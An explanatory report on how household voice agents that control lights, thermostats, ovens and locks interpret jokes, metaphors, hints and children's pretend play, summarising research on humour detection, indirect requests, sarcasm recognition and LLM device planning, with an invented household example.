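# Whimsical and Figurative Requests to Household Agents That Control Physical Devices

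## How a spoken request becomes a device action

A household agent is software that takes requests in everyday language and operates devices in a home, such as lights, heating, kitchen appliances and door locks. Amazon's Alexa and Google's Gemini for Home are commercial examples. Home Assistant is open source, and its developers publish much of how it works. Changing the state of a physical device, for instance by heating a room or unlocking a door, is called *actuation*. Amazon (2023) reported that customers had connected more than 400 million devices to Alexa and used it hundreds of millions of times a week to control them.

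People sometimes joke or exaggerate instead of giving these agents plain commands, and their children play make-believe near microphones that may be connected to an oven. A *figurative request* uses words that the speaker does not mean literally but may still ask for something real. A *playful request* is a joke, absurdity or game addressed to the assistant, and it may not ask for any device action. *Pretend play* is speech inside a make-believe scene, where a real object can stand for an imaginary one, such as a sofa for a ship.

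Researchers have mostly studied two kinds of request that are plainer than whimsical or figurative ones. An *indirect request* is a statement or question that works as a request ("it feels sticky in here"). An *under-specified request* leaves out the device, the action, the setting or the trigger. The categories overlap. For example, "it's the Arctic in here" is figurative, indirect and under-specified. Few studies test jokes or make-believe on an agent that can operate real devices, so much of what can be said about them is inferred from studies of ordinary vague commands.

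### From the microphone to the device

*Assist pipelines*, the developer documentation for Home Assistant's voice assistant, Assist, divides the work into wake word detection, speech to text, intent recognition and text to speech. Choosing a device command and carrying it out both happen during intent recognition, but it is useful to treat each as a separate step, making six in total.

1. **Wake word.** The speaker or display listens for a set phrase, such as "Okay Nabu" or "Hey Google", and the rest of the chain waits until it hears one. There are exceptions. Gemini for Home has an optional setting, which Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* describes, that keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer. A remark that a child makes to a sibling just after a story can therefore reach the assistant as a request.

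2. **Speech recognition.** Software turns the sound into text. In Home Assistant's pipeline the next stage receives that text, with some details such as the language and the device that picked up the voice. A giggle or a dragon's roar leaves no trace in the transcript, and these are the cues a person in the room would use to tell that a game was going on. Some products carry more forward: Google's assistant can match a voice to a known member of the household.

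3. **Interpretation.** The agent works out what the text asks for, if anything.

4. **Choice of device command.** The agent settles on an action and a target. "Turn on the kitchen lights" becomes an instruction to switch on everything of the type "light" in the area "kitchen". The set of device commands that an agent proposes in answer to a request is its *action plan*.

5. **Execution.** With Alexa, Amazon sends a message to software that the device's manufacturer has written, and the manufacturer's cloud service changes the state of the device. An instruction to unlock has the same effect on the lock whether the sentence behind it was an order or a line from a game.

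6. **Spoken reply.** The agent reports back ("Turned Living Room lights on"). Often this is the first the speaker hears of how the agent took the request, and by then the device has already changed.

Whimsy causes most of its trouble at steps 3 and 4, and on those two steps the older and newer assistants differ most.

### Fixed commands and language models

Older assistants compare the transcript with a set of sentence patterns, and Home Assistant's built-in agent still works this way. Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist* gives examples such as "turn on the living room light", "lock all the doors" and "open the main door". It tells users to say device names exactly as they have defined them or to create an alias. Amazon acknowledged in 2023 that Alexa's customers had to remember "specific phrases and device names".

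When a sentence matches no pattern, no device acts. Home Assistant's *Conversation API* returns the error code `no_intent_match` with a stock apology, "Sorry, I didn't understand that". If the sentence names a device or room the home does not have, the API returns `no_valid_targets` instead.

The newer kind uses a large language model (LLM) for steps 3 and 4. An LLM is a program trained on a lot of text to continue the text it receives. It cannot switch anything on by itself, so the surrounding software gives it *tools*, which are functions it can call by name. Home Assistant builds a prompt that contains an overview of the home's devices, with their names, rooms and current states, and instructions for operating them. The model outputs a tool call, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model then either calls another tool or writes a reply. Home Assistant's sample code for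 developers allows ten rounds of this. Academic prototypes such as the one in *SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) let an LLM choose each step before Home Assistant opened its own device controls to LLMs in June 2024 (Home Assistant, *AI agents for the smart home*, 2024).

The built-in tools can control the same devices as the old matcher, namely those the owner has "exposed" to the voice assistant. Adding an LLM therefore widens the range of sentences that can trigger an action, without giving the agent any new control over the house. If an owner exposed the front-door lock so that they could say "lock all the doors" at bedtime, a metaphor about doors could also operate the lock once they add an LLM.

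Manufacturers advertise this breadth. In Amazon's 2023 examples, "Alexa, I'm cold" turns up the heat, and "make it look spooky in here" sets a temporary lighting scene. Amazon's current help page, *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, states that Alexa will act on general statements about the home such as "It's dark in this room". *100 new ways to make your day easier with Gemini for Home* (Alexander, 2026), a Google product manager's list of suggestions, includes examples in which the assistant responds to "a little chilly" and sets the living-room lights to "the color of the ocean". The list also suggests asking the assistant to preheat the oven to 350 degrees and to tell a bedtime story about a dragon who is afraid of fire, two requests that go through the same microphone after the same wake phrase.

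These product descriptions contain no success rates, but they make it reasonable to expect that an LLM agent will usually find something to do with a figurative sentence. The way the agent works also supports this expectation. It has a list of devices, a description of what each tool does, and enough general knowledge to connect cold with heating or lava with red light. It can also answer in words without calling a tool. But it has no automatic stop like that of the old matcher, which could only apologize when it didn't recognize a sentence.

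Amazon and Google both acknowledge that LLMs are unpredictable. At the launch of Alexa+, Amazon wrote that this unpredictability is sometimes acceptable in chat, "but not when you're controlling devices in your home", and said it had built systems to tie answers to accurate information. 9to5Google quotes Google calling Gemini "non-deterministic", which means it may handle the same request differently each time. Some users report that even plain commands have become less dependable, according to TechRadar's *Should you upgrade to Gemini for Home?*.

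Many Home Assistant households run both designs together. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) explains that, by default, the fixed matcher tries each sentence first and passes on only what it cannot match. The matcher handles "Turn on the kitchen light", while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" can go to the LLM. This order is meant for speed and economy, but it also means that the requests reaching the LLM are disproportionately vague, odd or joking, because the matcher has already handled the ordinary commands.

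### An illustrative household

An invented household with five connected devices illustrates the difference. On a winter evening, the living-room lamp and the oven are off, the colour light strip in the kitchen is white, the thermostat is at 19°C and the front-door lock is engaged. The agent hears three requests, the last from a child.

| Request | Literal reading | Figurative reading | Playful reading |
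| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It's the Arctic in here" | A false statement about where the house is. No device changes. | The speaker is cold and wants heat. The thermostat goes up, by an amount the speaker has not given. | A joke about the weather, or the start of a polar expedition. No device changes, or the strip turns ice blue. |
| "Turn the kitchen into a volcano" | An impossible order. No device changes. | The speaker wants the look of lava. The strip turns red and orange. | A game in which the agent supplies an eruption in words or sound. The strip may flicker. |
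| "Open the castle gates, the dragon is coming" | The home has no castle gates. No device changes. | The gates are the front door, and somebody is outside. The door unlocks. | The gates are two sofa cushions, or thin air. The agent answers in character and the door stays locked. |

An adult who mentions the Arctic in January is most likely speaking figuratively. However, the speaker could be grumbling to someone else in the room and not want the agent to do anything.

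An agent could mistakenly associate "volcano" with the oven, because volcanoes are hot and the request names the kitchen. The oven is the one appliance in the room that could start a fire, and none of the readings in the table requires it.

The castle gates are the hardest of the three, because the child could be asking for a real door to be opened. The dragon may be a parent who is playing along but is on the doorstep without keys. Home Assistant also treats unlocking a lock and opening it as different actions. A child who shouts "open" has used the word for the stronger one, which releases the latch on locks that support it.

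A fixed matcher would act on none of the three requests. The Arctic and volcano requests fit no pattern. The castle gates request is closer to a match, since "open the main door" is a built-in sentence, but no device in the home is named "castle gates". (A family that plays this game every night could add the name as an alias for the lock, which would make the request an ordinary command.) An LLM agent with the same five devices would probably raise the heating and turn the kitchen lights red, and most people would be pleased with both. It might also unlock the door, because the castle gates request is about opening something and one of its devices is a lock. An older version of Home Assistant's prompt tells the model to use `HassTurnOff` "to unlock a lock", and the same tool switches off a lamp, so the two calls differ only in the device they name.

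However, fixed matching protects a household from make-believe commands only when the wording is strange. If the child shouts "lock all the doors" as the dragon approaches, the words match a built-in sentence and the doors lock.

### Two errors and two kinds of question

A *wrong action* is a device change that the speaker did not want or had no authority to order. In the castle gates example, unlocking the front door is a wrong action if the parents have forbidden it, even if the child sincerely wants it open. A *missed action* is a failure to make a device change that the speaker wanted. A *substitution error* is a wrong action in which the agent operates another device because the one the request needs does not exist or cannot do what was asked. For example, someone asks for the blinds to drop like a portcullis, and the agent turns off the lamp because the home has no blinds.

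Moving from fixed commands to an LLM makes missed requests less common but mistaken actions more common. A command matcher misses a plea for warmth, so the user has to walk to the thermostat. An LLM agent responds to the plea, but its readiness to act also makes it more likely to operate a lock by mistake. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the device, since a lamp that comes on by mistake does almost no harm.

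The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. When the matcher misses a request, the user hears an apology and the software records an error. When a misreading produces a valid command, no error is recorded. The dozen error codes in Home Assistant's pipeline cover missing components, timeouts, silence and crashes, and if the lock turns when the agent tells it to, the system logs a success. Checks on the model's output catch only some misreadings. In the building-automation system described in *SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), deterministic code checks that each command is well formed and that its device, action and settings are valid before dispatching it. That would stop a command to a device the home does not have, but it would let a mistaken "unlock the front door" through, because the door exists and can unlock. Wu and colleagues note that a command may be valid in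 form and wrong in meaning.

The spoken reply may not show whether the system understood the request. Small systems such as the one in Birkmose, Reece and colleagues (2025), *On-Device LLMs for Home Assistant*, use a single model to produce both the device command and the spoken reply. If the model has mistaken a game for an order, its reply is likely to describe the result as a completed task.

The agent can also ask for clarification or confirmation before it acts. A *clarification* asks what the speaker means, such as "Are you cold, or are we exploring?" A *confirmation* asks the speaker to approve a named action, such as "Shall I unlock the front door?" Home Assistant's older prompt instructs the model to clarify which area a user means when the user wants every device of some type switched on and the home has more than one such device. In the 2025 announcement, an agent that hears "It's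 dark" might seek confirmation by asking whether the speaker would like some lights on.

Clarification and confirmation are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent asks a question before acting. But a clarification can reveal a reading that the agent had not considered, whereas a confirmation tests only the reading it has already chosen. A confirmation is also inadequate if the person answering lacks the authority to approve the action. For example, a child pretending that a dragon is coming to the house may say yes when asked whether to unlock the front door.

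## Telling playful and figurative requests from literal ones

An agent will ask "Are you cold, or are we exploring?" only if it has already recognized that the user's sentence might not be literal. Research on this step mostly concerns shopping requests, recorded sarcasm and laboratory robots, so its implications for ovens and door locks are largely inferred.

### How people joke with an assistant

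Researchers from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Amazon proposed a taxonomy of playful requests to Alexa in *Alexa, What Do You Do for Fun?* (Shani, Libov and colleagues, 2021) and revised it in *Alexa, Do You Want to Build a Snowman?* (Shani, Libov and colleagues, 2022). Both versions cover only requests that users make for entertainment, not to get a task done.

The top level of the taxonomy follows three old theories of humour. According to relief theory, laughter releases tension about taboo subjects. In incongruity theory, people laugh when what they get clashes with what they expect. In superiority theory, which goes back to Plato, they laugh at the failings of others. Shani and colleagues extend superiority theory to machines, since part of the fun of asking Alexa to find Nemo is that Alexa can't do it.

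| Theory | Kind of request | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relief | Sexual or toilet humour | "Order poop" |
| Incongruity | Impossible for anyone, illegal, or about facts that do not exist | "Turn off the moon", "Steal one million dollar for me", "Will I ever win the lottery?" |
| Incongruity | Impossible or forbidden for the assistant, or about facts it cannot know | "Make me a cup of coffee", "Turn off lights in my neighbor's apartment", "What is the color of my eyes?" |
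| Incongruity | Possible but improbable | "Set an alarm clock for every two minutes", "Order a rotten watermelon" |
| Superiority | Small talk, praise and insults, cultural references, tautologies | "Today is my birthday", "You suck", "Who let the dogs out?", "How old will I be when I will be nineteen?" |

The boundaries between categories are loose. The 2021 version had a separate personification category for requests that treat the assistant as a person, such as "Will you go on a date with me?" The 2022 version dropped that category and put the same question under things an assistant cannot do.

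To build the taxonomy, the team began with 400 shopping requests that Amazon's annotators had labelled "user is playing around". Three researchers checked the labels and agreed almost perfectly. The team then guessed what other forms each type of humour might take, wrote more than 1,400 search patterns in 16 broad categories, and ran them on a random sample of a week's general Alexa traffic. The traffic did not support some of the guesses, such as that people would try to buy countries. The patterns are public in Amazon's *Humor patterns used for querying Alexa traffic*, but they are not a collection of real jokes because they record what the researchers expected people to say.

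For the 2022 paper, annotators picked out 1,692 truly playful requests from a sample of a few tens of thousands. Incongruity accounted for 57.1% of these, superiority for 28.6% and relief for 14.3%. The most common subcategories were feedback to the assistant, small talk, and questions without an answer, such as Alexa's favourite Pokémon. Most of these requests involve no device action. Playful requests are so rare in ordinary traffic that the team first removed the types of command least likely to contain them, such as turning the music down. The percentages therefore cannot show how often a command to a device is a joke.

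A related weakness is that the labelled sample came from shopping rather than device control. Shoppers joke by asking for absurd goods, so the labels would not show how people might joke with a household agent, such as by asking for an earthquake or telling the lamps to dance. The stakes are also lower in shopping, where a customer can usually cancel an order.

### Detecting a joke automatically

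Shani and colleagues built a detector only for personification, the most common kind of play in the traffic they saw in 2021. They had no labelled examples to train it on, so they used the personal questions people ask each other when speed dating. They collected 5,874 of these from dating websites and forums ("who taught you how to ride a bike?") and matched them with 5,874 ordinary questions to Alexa. They trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model than those in current assistants, on both sets, adding measures of how simple and how emotional each question was.

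The researchers then used the detector in a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person secretly writes some of the replies that participants think come from a machine. They invited 101 people to chat for half an hour over WhatsApp with an imaginary assistant called Shirley. For the control group, Shirley gave Alexa's answers. For the treatment group, the detector screened each question, and if it found personification and Alexa had no scripted reply, a researcher wrote one on the spot. When asked whether it often went to the beach, Shirley replied that sand and water were bad for its complexion.

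On a scale from 0 to 1, satisfaction averaged 0.73 in the treatment group and 0.59 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Enjoyment and willingness to recommend Shirley were also higher in the treatment group, but those differences narrowly missed significance. Sixteen expert annotators who read transcripts without knowing the group saw a far larger gap in satisfaction, 0.90 against 0.09. The participants had also been reacting to factors such as the synthetic voice and waits of about two minutes per answer. The study is good evidence that people like an assistant to recognize jokes and reply playfully, at least when a human writes the replies. Shirley had no devices to operate, so the study could not measure what happens when a detector mistakes an order for a joke.

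The detector is less accurate than its scores suggest. Its precision was 0.98, meaning that 98% of the questions it flagged treated Shirley as a person, and its recall was 0.86, meaning that it caught 86% of such questions. But the researchers had told participants to ask personal questions, and 94% of the questions were personal, so a program that flagged every question would have had a precision of 0.94. The published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the few questions that were not personal.

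If it made the same mistake in a home where one request in a hundred was playful, only about three in every hundred requests it flagged as playful would actually be playful. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it extrapolates from a few dozen questions asked by people in a chatty mood, and "turn off the hall light" is nothing like a speed-dating question. Still, jokes are rare among household requests, so even with a low rate of false alarms, an agent could dismiss more real orders than jokes.

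### When a joke becomes an order

Asking Alexa to "make me a cup of coffee" was a joke because Alexa could not make coffee. Shani and colleagues point out that the request stops being playful once the assistant controls a coffee maker, as asking for a pizza had already turned from a joke into a legitimate request. They expect people to invent new jokes in response.

Nobody can sort household requests into jokes and orders without knowing which devices the home has. "Turn off the moon" is absurd in most houses but routine in one where the owner has named the nursery's moon-shaped lamp Moon. A detector trained on last year's jokes, or a list of scripted replies, can therefore go out of date when someone buys an appliance. What counts as small talk also changes. The 2022 count treated "It is cold outside" as playful chat, but Amazon now tells customers that Alexa will act on a remark about a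 dark room.

Whether a request is a joke also depends on what the speaker believes the agent can do. Suppose a dinner guest who has never seen a connected oven says, "Alexa, put the oven on, we're having roast unicorn". The guest thinks the order is harmless because Alexa can't turn on an oven. The agent's device list shows that the oven can heat, but not what the guest believes. The joke was safe until the family connected the oven, and they probably didn't consider this risk when they did.

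### Idiom, exaggeration and comparison

The taxonomy covers requests that people make for fun and leaves out figurative requests from people who want something done.

An *idiom* is a fixed phrase whose meaning can't be worked out from its individual words. "Kill the lights" is easy for a language model to interpret because the phrase is common and has no sensible literal reading. Idioms are harder when the literal reading is a plausible device command. Someone playing cards may say "time to turn up the heat", or someone discussing a job offer may say "leave the door open". *BRoverbs* (2025) summarizes a 2024 test by Mi and colleagues of 13 language models on 402 English idioms. Each idiom appeared in one context that made it literal and another that made it figurative. Even the strongest models had difficulty and often defaulted to the figurative sense. Those models are now old, but if newer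 ones do the same, an agent could mistake "leave the door open", said by someone carrying in shopping, for a remark about keeping options open.

*Hyperbole* is deliberate exaggeration. A listener can reliably tell from "It's a thousand degrees in here" that the speaker wants the room cooler, but not by how much. For absurd quantities in shopping, Shani and colleagues suggest comparing the number with what people normally buy. A similar check could work for device settings if it took account of the device, since 200 degrees is normal for an oven but not for a bedroom. The check can catch only exaggerations that go beyond the normal range. It could miss "Make it 30 in here" said sarcastically by someone who is already too hot, because a thermostat may well accept 30.

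A *metaphor* describes one thing as another ("this kitchen is a cave"), and a *simile* makes the comparison openly with a word such as "like" or "as". The same comparison can express opposite requests. Someone who says "this kitchen is a cave" is probably complaining and wants more light, while someone who says "make the bedroom like a cave" wants less. An agent that connects caves with darkness still has to work out whether the speaker is describing the room as it is or as they want it to be.

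### Requests in the form of remarks

A request can be indirect without using a figure of speech. The philosopher John Searle used the term *indirect speech act* for an utterance that performs one act by means of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains that asking whether someone can pass the salt is normally also a request to pass it, and telling someone they are standing on your foot is normally also a demand that they move.

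People commonly make indirect requests by asking whether the listener can do something ("Could you…?") or by saying they want it done ("I need…"). These forms work because a request makes sense only if the listener is able to do the thing and the speaker wants it done. Software can use this pattern to infer what a speaker means. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) gave robots mechanisms for inferring intended meaning that handled every indirect form found in their experiments.

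A hint such as "it's dark in here" follows no such formula, and philosophers disagree about whether hints are requests at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who asks a smoker "Do you intend to quit?" The speaker probably hopes the smoker will quit, but showing that hope is different from suggesting it. On this view, a remark counts as a request only if the speaker intends it as one and the listener could reasonably tell. The philosopher Rodney Bertolet goes further and argues that supposed indirect speech acts merely indicate what the speaker wants or hopes, so the speaker performs no second speech act.

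This matters for an agent because a person can want a warmer room without wanting the agent to change the heating. They may be about to put on a jumper, or know that their partner is too hot. A remark is more likely to be a request if it follows a wake word, since people seldom tell a speaker about the lighting unless they want it changed. But many people in the Alexa data simply tell the assistant about their birthdays and the weather.

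Taking every request literally is not a practical alternative. Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, asked 49 people either to order a meal from a robot waiter or to direct a robot to knock down towers of cans. Of the 295 utterances that concerned the task, 52% were indirect, with an average share of 75% in the restaurant task and 16% in the can task. For half the participants, the robot took every indirect request literally and answered "I need you to…" with the phrase in the paper's title. These participants needed a median of six utterances to finish, compared with four for the others. One participant asked for water about ten times, in various polite forms, before "My order is water" worked.

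In *Can you pass that tool?* (Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2025), participants whose robot understood indirect requests also gave higher ratings for team performance and trust, although interviews suggested that hints suit some tasks better than others. The 36 participants worked across a table from a robot that two experimenters discreetly controlled, because the experimenters did not think software could yet interpret such requests reliably in real time.

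More recent models do fairly well until the hint becomes faint. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, showed eight models a picture of a situation together with an indirect request, and asked them to choose the speaker's intention from four options. The test has 102 items, 45 in English and 57 in Korean. Google's Gemini 3 chose correctly on 93% of the English items and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 82%, and both did somewhat worse in Korean. Newer models have since replaced both. The researchers graded the requests by how much they left unsaid:

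| Type of request | Example | Average of all eight models, English | Average of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional form | "Can you open the window?" | 80% | 93% |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 85% | 100% |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 45% | 70% |

Household remarks such as "it feels sticky in here" resemble the mild hints, which the models handled worst. A typical error was to treat the sentence as a plain description of the scene. In a home, the agent would then fail to act. The test largely misses the opposite error, treating a plain remark as a request, because every item contains a real request. A model that treated every remark as a request could therefore score very well and still annoy people at home with actions they hadn't asked for.

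### Cues and where they mislead

**Wording.** The words of a request can rule out some readings, but they don't always show whether the speaker is joking. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that adding "please" to "Can you pass the salt?" rules out reading it as only a question about the listener's abilities. The request could still be playful, since a polite child can say "please turn off the moon". Single words are also poor evidence of a joke. Shani and colleagues contrast "order dog poop bags", a sensible purchase, with "buy dog poop". They also suggest matching requests against film quotations and song lyrics, which would catch "open the pod bay doors", a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A match would identify the source of the words but not the speaker's intent, since a science-fiction fan with both hands full may use that line to get the garage open.

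An impossible request is a strong sign that the speaker is joking or speaking figuratively, and an agent can easily check whether a request is possible against its list of devices. But people also make impossible requests in earnest. A visitor who asks for the blinds to close may not know that they have to be closed by hand with a cord. A possible request may also be a joke, as with the guest and the oven.

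Earlier turns in the dialogue help a great deal when they establish a game. If the agent has just told a story about a dragon, "it's getting hot in here" is more likely to belong to the story. But a game can end without anyone saying so, and the next person to speak may not have been playing. A parent who walks in halfway through the story and says the same sentence may want the heating off. Children make this harder still, because they can move in and out of pretend play from one sentence to the next.

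**Sensor readings and surroundings.** The time of day can change what a remark asks for. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "It's dark in here", which calls for the lamp in the evening and for open curtains in the early morning. A temperature reading can help the agent interpret "it's the Arctic in here". At 14°C the speaker is probably cold, and at 23°C they may be joking about the air conditioning. But someone with a fever can feel frozen at 23°C, and the thermostat may be in a hallway that is warmer than the speaker's room.

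Kim and colleagues' test gives a rough idea of how much the surroundings contribute. When they shuffled the pictures so that each request came with an unrelated scene, Gemini 3's score on the English items fell from 93% to 80% and GPT-5.2's from 82% to 73%. They conclude that the models use the visual context. The drop supports that, but 80% is far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the models must have been able to answer most items from the wording of the request and the answer options.

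**Tone of voice.** People often signal sarcasm through tone. "Oh good, even more light" can be thanks or a complaint, and tone may be the only way to tell which. Transcripts don't record it. Some newer models process the audio directly, but 2026 tests of sarcasm recognition suggest that they do not yet use tone well.

*CLASH* (2026) tested one of them, Qwen3-Omni, on speech altered to preserve either the words or the *prosody*, meaning the pitch, rhythm and stress of the voice. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sarcastic clip higher than a sincere one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. Qwen3-Omni's AUROC was 0.139 higher with the words preserved than with the prosody preserved on one collection of conversations, and 0.299 higher on MUStARD, a collection of television comedy clips. The model evidently relied more on words than on prosody. Tone alone may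 also carry less information than one would expect, since simple classifiers that used only standard acoustic measurements scored between 0.456 and 0.503 on the conversations.

Models that do respond to tone may respond to the wrong features of it. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) examined two models on English and Mandarin recordings and found that they associated sarcasm with a generally expressive delivery, which differed from how the sarcastic speakers in the recordings sounded. Altering only pitch and pauses could lead a model to mistake as many as 60% of sincere clips for sarcasm. This kind of error is worrying in a household agent because people can be both expressive and sincere, as when someone shouts "turn the oven off!" over a smoke alarm.

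Acted sarcasm is also easier to detect than everyday sarcasm. *ProSarc* (2026) describes a detector that uses only sound and flags moments when the voice departs from the speaker's overall emotional tone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was 75.3 on an extended version of MUStARD and 62.9 on spontaneous speech, which is closer to how people talk in a kitchen. *HPSU* (2025) tested speech models on a broader range of tasks that involve understanding hidden intentions and emotions, using more than 20,000 samples in English and Chinese. The best models still did considerably worse than people.

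Some sarcasm can't be recognized from sound alone. People who reviewed the 50 clips that ProSarc's detector was least certain about judged that 24% needed visual cues, which a smart speaker without a camera cannot get. The detector also tended to be less certain when human annotators disagreed, so when it is uncertain, another person in the room may have been unsure too.

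## Turning a figurative request into device settings

An agent that interprets "it's the Arctic in here" as a request for warmth still has to pick a device and a temperature, because the sentence specifies neither. Similarly, "make it cozy in here" doesn't specify a brightness level. *Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies how an LLM fills in such missing details. Its commands are vague rather than whimsical, but an agent asked to turn the kitchen into a volcano also has to translate a loose description into a list of settings.

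### From "cozy" to a number

The first prototype that King and colleagues built sends a single prompt to an LLM. The prompt contains brief instructions, the user's command and a "home template", which lists the home's rooms, devices and adjustable settings in JSON, a text format for structured data. Each setting appears with the type of value it accepts. A much simplified template for one room could look like this:

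```
{"livingroom": {
   "lamp": {"brightness": "number", "color": "text"},
   "thermostat": {"temperature": "number"}}}
```

The instructions tell the model to return the relevant devices with values filled in and a short explanation, or to return the status "failure" if no device is relevant. For "make it cozy in here", the plan could be:

```
{"status": "success",
 "devices": {"livingroom": {
   "lamp": {"brightness": 30, "color": "warm white"},
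   "thermostat": {"temperature": 70}}},
 "explanation": "Dimmed the lamp and warmed the room."}
```

Ordinary software then reads the plan and sends the values to the devices. For lasting requests such as "help me save energy", a second version of the prompt adds the home's sensors, and the model returns both a trigger and an action.

The model connects "cozy" to the lamp through associations in the text it learned from, where cozy rooms tend to have low, warm light, since the template doesn't mention coziness. Device names therefore matter a great deal. From the name `lamp`, the model can infer both what the device can do and what people use lamps for, such as reading or setting a mood. Smart plugs show this best because a plug can power almost anything, and a name like `humidifier_plug` or `guitar_amp_plug` identifies its use. If a colour strip still has its factory name, the model has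 less to connect with a volcano. Names could also mislead the model. If a family calls its robot vacuum Dragon, "the dragon is coming" mentions a device.

The numbers come from the same associations. When the command was "help me wind down", OpenAI's GPT-4 set the thermostat to "a comfortable 68 degrees" (20°C), which is a typical setting but not necessarily this household's. The template also leaves out the current settings, so the model can't determine whether 68 would raise or lower the temperature. Someone who feels chilly at 22°C could ask for warmth and get a lower target. King and colleagues acknowledge that "make it less chilly in here" depends on the current state of the room, but leave that problem to later work.

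### Forty commands in three model homes

To test the quality of such plans, the team wrote 40 commands modelled on popular routines from IFTTT, a service that lets people link triggers to device actions by hand. They chose these routines because they reasoned that people build one when a plain request doesn't work. The commands cover temperature, lighting, security, energy saving, atmosphere, cleaning robots and other appliances. The team ran each command in three model homes with the same rooms and sensors but different devices. The first had only smart lights, the second also had climate control and entertainment, and the third had all of these plus security devices, a robot vacuum and small appliances.

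GPT-4 produced the 120 action plans. Twenty people, from students to pensioners, each rated their satisfaction with 30 plans on a five-point scale and gave a reason for each rating. Each plan had five raters, for a total of 600 ratings.

Raters consistently liked 47% of the plans, consistently disliked 13%, and disagreed about the other 40%. A plan counted as consistently liked if its rating was above the average for all the plans and its raters disagreed less than usual, so the 47% reflects how the plans compared with each other, not how many met a fixed standard. In absolute terms, raters gave the top mark, "very satisfied", 275 times out of 600.

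Three researchers sorted the reasons behind the other 325 labels into seven kinds of failure.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No option exists | The plan uses an irrelevant device because nothing in the home would do | "Stop cleaning after sunset": the plan orders the smart speaker to stop cleaning |
| Option exists | The plan leaves out a useful device, or the model refuses although the home could help | "Make it less stuffy in here": the plan sets the thermostat but ignores the diffuser |
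| Extra | The plan adds devices beyond those needed | "Give me some privacy": the lights go off, and a rater wanted them on |
| Hallucinated | The plan uses a device that the home doesn't have | "Don't clean when people are here": the plan turns off an imaginary robot |
| Setting | The value is wrong or depends on something the model doesn't know | "Make it cozy in here": the plan lowers the speaker's volume, which may already be low |
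| Suboptimal sensor | A lasting routine relies on a poor sensor | "Help me sleep better": the plan relies on a motion detector |
| Trigger value | A lasting routine starts at an illogical or undefined point | "Turn the heat off when it's hot outside": the plan doesn't define hot |

Plans with the substitution error "No option exists" had the lowest average rating, followed by plans with a hallucinated device. Both failures were rarer in better-equipped homes, where raters complained more often that the agent had overlooked a device. When a home could meet the goal, the most common failure was including an extra device. This is a concern because an LLM that tends to add devices could include the oven when a user asks for a volcano in the kitchen.

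### Scoring a plan without raters

King and colleagues also scored plans automatically. For each kind of goal, they used the IFTTT routines to decide which types of device were relevant. Then, for each command *c*:

- **False positive:** fp(c) = 1 if the plan targets at least one device but the home has no relevant device. Otherwise fp(c) = 0.
- **False negative:** fn(c) = 1 if the plan targets no device but the home has a relevant one. Otherwise fn(c) = 0.
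- **Relevance:** r(c) = (relevant devices targeted − irrelevant devices targeted) ÷ all devices targeted. It runs from −1 to 1, and a refusal counts as 0.

FP, FN and Rel are the averages of these values over all the commands, and accuracy is 1 − (FP + FN). (The relevance formula here follows the paper's verbal description. The printed one compares the plan with everything the home supports, so a lamp would count as relevant to a request for heat. That can't produce the scores of −1 that the paper reports.)

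Suppose a home has two lights and a television, and an agent receives four commands:

| Command | Plan | fp | fn | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Make it less bright" | Dims both lights and turns off the television | 0 | 0 | (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33 |
| "Make it less chilly in here" | Turns both lights orange | 1 | 0 | (0 − 2) ÷ 2 = −1 |
| "Make it cozy in here" | Refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Let the guest in" | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

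FP and FN are both 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25, accuracy is 0.5, and relevance is (0.33 − 1) ÷ 4, or about −0.17.

These measures depend only on which devices a plan controls. If someone says "lock up" and the agent unlocks the front door, the plan still gets a perfect relevance score because a lock is the right kind of device. The measures are therefore better at detecting useless actions than dangerous ones.

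On the 120 test cases, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 0.84 at its most predictable setting, with false positives on 16% and no false negatives. Its relevance score was between 0.63 and 0.67, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 0.68, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 scored between 0.62 and 0.65. These models date from 2022 and 2023, and leading products stopped using them long ago, so the scores are out of date. The list of failures is still useful because it describes ways a plan can go wrong whatever model produces it.

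### The guest at the door

One command in the study, "let the guest in", is similar to "open the castle gates". In the home that had only lights, GPT-4 responded by turning on the entry light at 60% brightness. One rater was satisfied because the model had used the most helpful device available. Another was very unsatisfied and wanted to be told that the home couldn't do the task. A third was neutral, saying that a light helps a guest to enter but doesn't let them in.

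The automatic measure counts this as a false positive because the IFTTT routine behind the command unlocks a door. The wording may be the worst part of the response, because it described the light as turned on "to let the guest in", which someone upstairs could take to mean the door was open.

The same plan might succeed in a game. A child who wants the castle gates open would probably enjoy seeing the hall light up, and the door would stay locked. Whether a substitute works depends on whether a real guest is outside, and the model can't learn that from a home template.

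### Checking first, then planning

The full Sasha system divides the work of the single prompt into stages:

1. **Clarifying.** The LLM judges whether any device in the home is relevant to the command. If none is, the system asks the user for more information and tries again.
2. **Filtering.** The LLM picks the smallest set of relevant devices.
3. **Planning.** The LLM assigns settings to those devices only.
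4. **Execution.** Ordinary code turns the settings into commands for the devices, without the LLM.
5. **Feedback.** The system describes what it has done, and the user can object in their own words.

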